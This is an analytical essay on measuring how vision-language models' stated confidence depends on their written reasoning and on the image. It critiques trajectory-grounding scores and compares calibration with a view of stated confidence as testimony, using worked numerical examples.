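It isn't clear that confidence should consistently fall after a phrase such as "wait". Suppose a model is working towards 54°, writes "wait", finds its mistake and answers 27°. The visible reasoning before the phrase contradicts 27°, and the reasoning after it may support 27°, so confidence in that answer should rise. A better test would first check whether replies with such phrases are wrong more often than others on equally hard questions, and then whether their confidence is lower.

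### Two scores for dependence on the reasoning

Yang and colleagues turned the experiments into two scores. Let $\mu$ be the average confidence implied by the probabilities of the eleven scores, divided by 10 so that it runs from 0 to 1. If $x$ is the image and question, $r$ the written description and reasoning, and $a$ the answer, the first score is

$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(x, r, a) - \mu(x, a)\big].$$

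TGS stands for trajectory-grounding score, where the trajectory is everything the model writes before stating its confidence. A positive score means that confidence is higher on average when the reasoning is visible.

The second score, TGS-pair, compares a good version of a reply with one that contains a single error. For the visual description $v$, with the remaining reasoning now written as $z$, it is

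$$\text{TGS-pair}_{\text{vision}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(x, v_{\text{good}}, z, a) - \mu(x, v_{\text{bad}}, z, a)\big].$$

There are matching scores for errors in the reasoning and in the answer, and the published figure averages all three. A large model wrote the good versions with the correct answer in hand. A smaller one inserted the errors in the descriptions and reasoning, for example by changing a count, and a simple rule changed the answers. These are averages over ten benchmarks:

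| Model | ECE | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after VL-Calibration | 0.116 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after VL-Calibration | 0.081 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

Calibration training cut the larger model's expected calibration error (ECE) by four fifths, while its TGS-self went from slightly positive to slightly negative. Yang and colleagues interpret the negative value as "anti-grounding", because hiding the reasoning raises the model's confidence.

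TGS-self can't support that reading, because a perfectly calibrated model that relies heavily on its reasoning would also score 0. If its confidence is correct both with and without the reasoning, the average in each case equals its accuracy, and the answers are the same in both:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{right} \mid x, r, a)\big] = P(\text{right}) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{right} \mid x, a)\big]$$

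Suppose half of a model's 100 answers are right. With the reasoning visible, it states 90% confidence for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 10% for the other 50, of which 5 are right. With the reasoning hidden, it states 50% for all of them, so its confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Each stated confidence has changed by 40 points, but the increases and decreases cancel, so TGS-self is 0. A positive score like the untrained model's 0.079 could simply mean that visible reasoning makes the model more overconfident. The mean absolute change in confidence would measure dependence better, as would the drop in AUROC when the reasoning is hidden.

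More dependence is not always better. Token confidence depends too much on the reasoning, which inflates it for both right and wrong answers. But Welch and colleagues found no systematic inflation in models' stated confidence.

TGS-pair is the more informative score because there is a correct direction for confidence to change. Its values are low partly because the errors in the test are so small. The median share of words changed is 1.6% in the descriptions and 1.3% in the reasoning. Another model, InternVL3.5-8B, picked out the faulty version in 72% to 76% of pairs. If it guessed whenever it saw no difference, it noticed the error in about half of the pairs.

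The pairs with a faulty description or faulty reasoning also keep the correct answer, so a model that checks this answer against the picture has good reason to stay confident in it. This objection doesn't apply to the trained models' visual score, which is supposed to rate the description itself and should fall when the description is false. That score was positive but low, and confidence responded least to the description across all the methods and sizes shown.

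Yang and colleagues' best evidence comes from the changed answers, where a wrong answer replaces the right one but the reasoning still leads to the right one. Confidence should fall sharply in these cases. For the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, the three scores average 0.084, so confidence in the wrong answer was at most about 25 points lower, unless one of the other two scores is negative. The same calculation gives a limit of about 20 points for the trained version. Some changes were hard to spot, but a model that compared its answer with its reasoning would surely react more strongly.

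Most of the ten benchmarks are mathematical, so Yang and colleagues also tested GQA, a set of questions about real scenes. On GQA, the 8-billion-parameter model's TGS-pair fell from 0.145 to 0.011 after VL-Calibration, a much bigger drop than on the main benchmarks. The effect may also be particular to this training method. In the swapping experiment, Yang and colleagues report that other kinds of calibration training reduced the independence but did not remove it.

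### Two baselines for the same model

Averaged over ten benchmarks, the ECE of the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B is 0.402 in the main comparison but 0.275 in a comparison with InternVL3.5-8B. According to an appendix, Yang and colleagues copied the ECE and AUROC values in the main comparison from the paper on VL-Calibration. The ten ECE values published there for this model do average 0.402.

They don't say where the 0.275 comes from. They probably measured it themselves, since the VL-Calibration paper has no results for the InternVL model listed beside it. The AUROC also differs (0.664 compared with 0.561). The copied figures include the inconsistent untrained results, such as the one on Geo3K, so 0.275 is the more believable baseline.

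The main contrast therefore combines one group's calibration results with another group's dependence scores, from different runs of the models. Calibration improved less where Yang and colleagues must have measured both calibration and dependence. On GQA, the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.246, and the 4-billion-parameter model's rose from 0.200 to 0.223.

### Confidence that rests on the picture

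A model that pays little attention to its written description may still be looking at the picture. The image stayed visible in all of these experiments, and the network doesn't need its own words to use it. *VL-Calibration* includes a test of this, which removes the pictures from DynaMath and leaves the questions as they were:

| Qwen3-VL-4B | Mean confidence with picture | Without picture |
|---|---|---|
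| Untrained | 93% | 70% |
| Trained with RLCR | 94% | 53% |
| Trained with VL-Calibration | 83% | 22% |

The model with the near-zero TGS-self lowered its confidence by 62 points when the picture was removed, so its confidence depends on having a picture, either directly or through what it writes without one. This doesn't show that it would detect a misread digit, which is a much finer judgement. Many models fail a different version of the easier test, recognizing that there is no picture. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), most models rarely chose "unknown" on yes/no questions about objects, even when the image was missing entirely.

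### Stated confidence as testimony

Yang and colleagues consider dependence on the reasoning a property that calibration leaves out. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, goes further and argues that calibration is the wrong standard for stated confidence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Calibration compares probabilities with accuracy, which suits signals that work like measurements, such as token probabilities.
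2. "I'm 95% sure" is testimony, a speech act. Someone who testifies owes reasons and should respond to defeaters, meaning evidence that undermines the claim.
3. When the claim is about a picture, the model is in the position of an eyewitness, whose right to be believed depends on what it perceived.
4. Trust in stated confidence should therefore depend on whether it responds to defeaters, whether it fits the reasons given, and whether words and picture cohere.

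A small probe tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification items, using noise, occlusion, textual challenges and pressure that added no information. The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but when the images were mildly degraded, its stated confidence stayed near the maximum even as the evidence it cited weakened.

With 30 items, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the probe can illustrate a failure but not measure how common it is. High confidence under mild damage can also be correct, as it was for photographs in light fog, so a model may mention the damage and still be right to be confident. The paper acknowledges that ordinary calibration detects the overconfidence in the probe, but argues that it misses the mismatch between the model's stated confidence and its reasons.

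The second premise is open to dispute. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses an argument by Butlin and Viebahn that chatbots cannot assert anything, because only an agent that others can sanction for breaking the norms of assertion can do so. Some evidence suggests that stated confidence at least behaves like an expression of commitment. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that in text models, including reasoning models, stated confidence is more closely related to whether the model stands by an answer or abstains than to whether the answer is right.

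Treating stated confidence as testimony doesn't make it a category error to measure its calibration. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain is making a statement and can give reasons for it, and Brier devised his score for such forecasts. Reductionists about testimony, as *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) describes them, deny that it deserves belief by default. A hearer then needs other grounds for belief, such as the speaker's record of accuracy. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) likewise argues that adjusting trust in an AI system to its track record is a way of treating its output as testimony.

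### Deciding on many answers

The best case for calibration comes from what people do with the figures. Suppose acting on a right answer gains $G$ and acting on a wrong one loses $L$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, acting pays on average when

$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If a right answer gains a company one unit and a mistake loses it four, the threshold for acting on an answer is 80%. A company that acts on 100 answers stated at 90% gains 50 units if 90 are right (90 − 4 × 10) but loses 50 if only 70 are right (70 − 4 × 30), however articulate the reasons given for them. The company needs to know how often answers stated at 90% are right, which is what calibration measures. None of the three norms for testimony provides a number for this calculation.

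The weakness of this reply is that frequencies come from past questions. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) reports that hiding the correct option in multiple-choice questions made the accuracy of vision-language models collapse, while their uncertainty barely changed. Confidence that had matched accuracy on the original questions would have been far too high on the altered ones. A model that detected that none of the options fitted the picture would have given some warning.

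Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, propose a standard that keeps the frequencies but also requires a response to evidence. For every state of the evidence $e$, such as the set of test results available so far, confidence before answering should satisfy

$$c(e) = P(\text{right} \mid e).$$

A model that meets this condition changes its stated confidence when new evidence changes its chance of being right. Li and colleagues trained four text models to meet it, using clinical diagnosis and questions that require combining several facts. The Brier score fell by up to 60%, and confidence responded to which evidence was present as well as how much. The condition doesn't require the model to give its reasons, so it only partly answers the testimony argument.

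### When the two standards disagree

Suppose three models read the address labels in photographs of 100 parcels. The label is sharp in 80 photographs, and each model reads 72 of these correctly. It is blurred in the other 20, and each model reads 8 of these correctly. Model A states 80% confidence every time. Model B mentions the blur when it sees it, and states 100% for sharp labels and 60% for blurred ones. All the blurred photographs come from one depot, and Model C states 40% whenever the question names that depot and 90% otherwise.

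| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Errors implied by the figures (actual: 20) | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Confidence falls when the label is blurred | no | yes | only at that depot |

Model A is better calibrated than Model B, but B does better by the testimony standard. A's figures are more useful for budgeting for misdirected parcels, and B's for choosing which 20 labels to recheck. If 80 of the next 100 labels are blurred, each model will read only 50 correctly, making A overconfident by 30 percentage points and B by 18. A correction fitted to B's figures on the first batch, which lowers 100% to 90% and 60% to 40%, would still be accurate on the second.

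Model C passes every test of calibration and ranking on the first batch, and its confidence figures are the same as those of a corrected Model B. The two models differ only in what those figures depend on. To detect this difference, someone would have to blur a label from another depot and check whether the stated confidence falls, and Model C's would stay at 90%.
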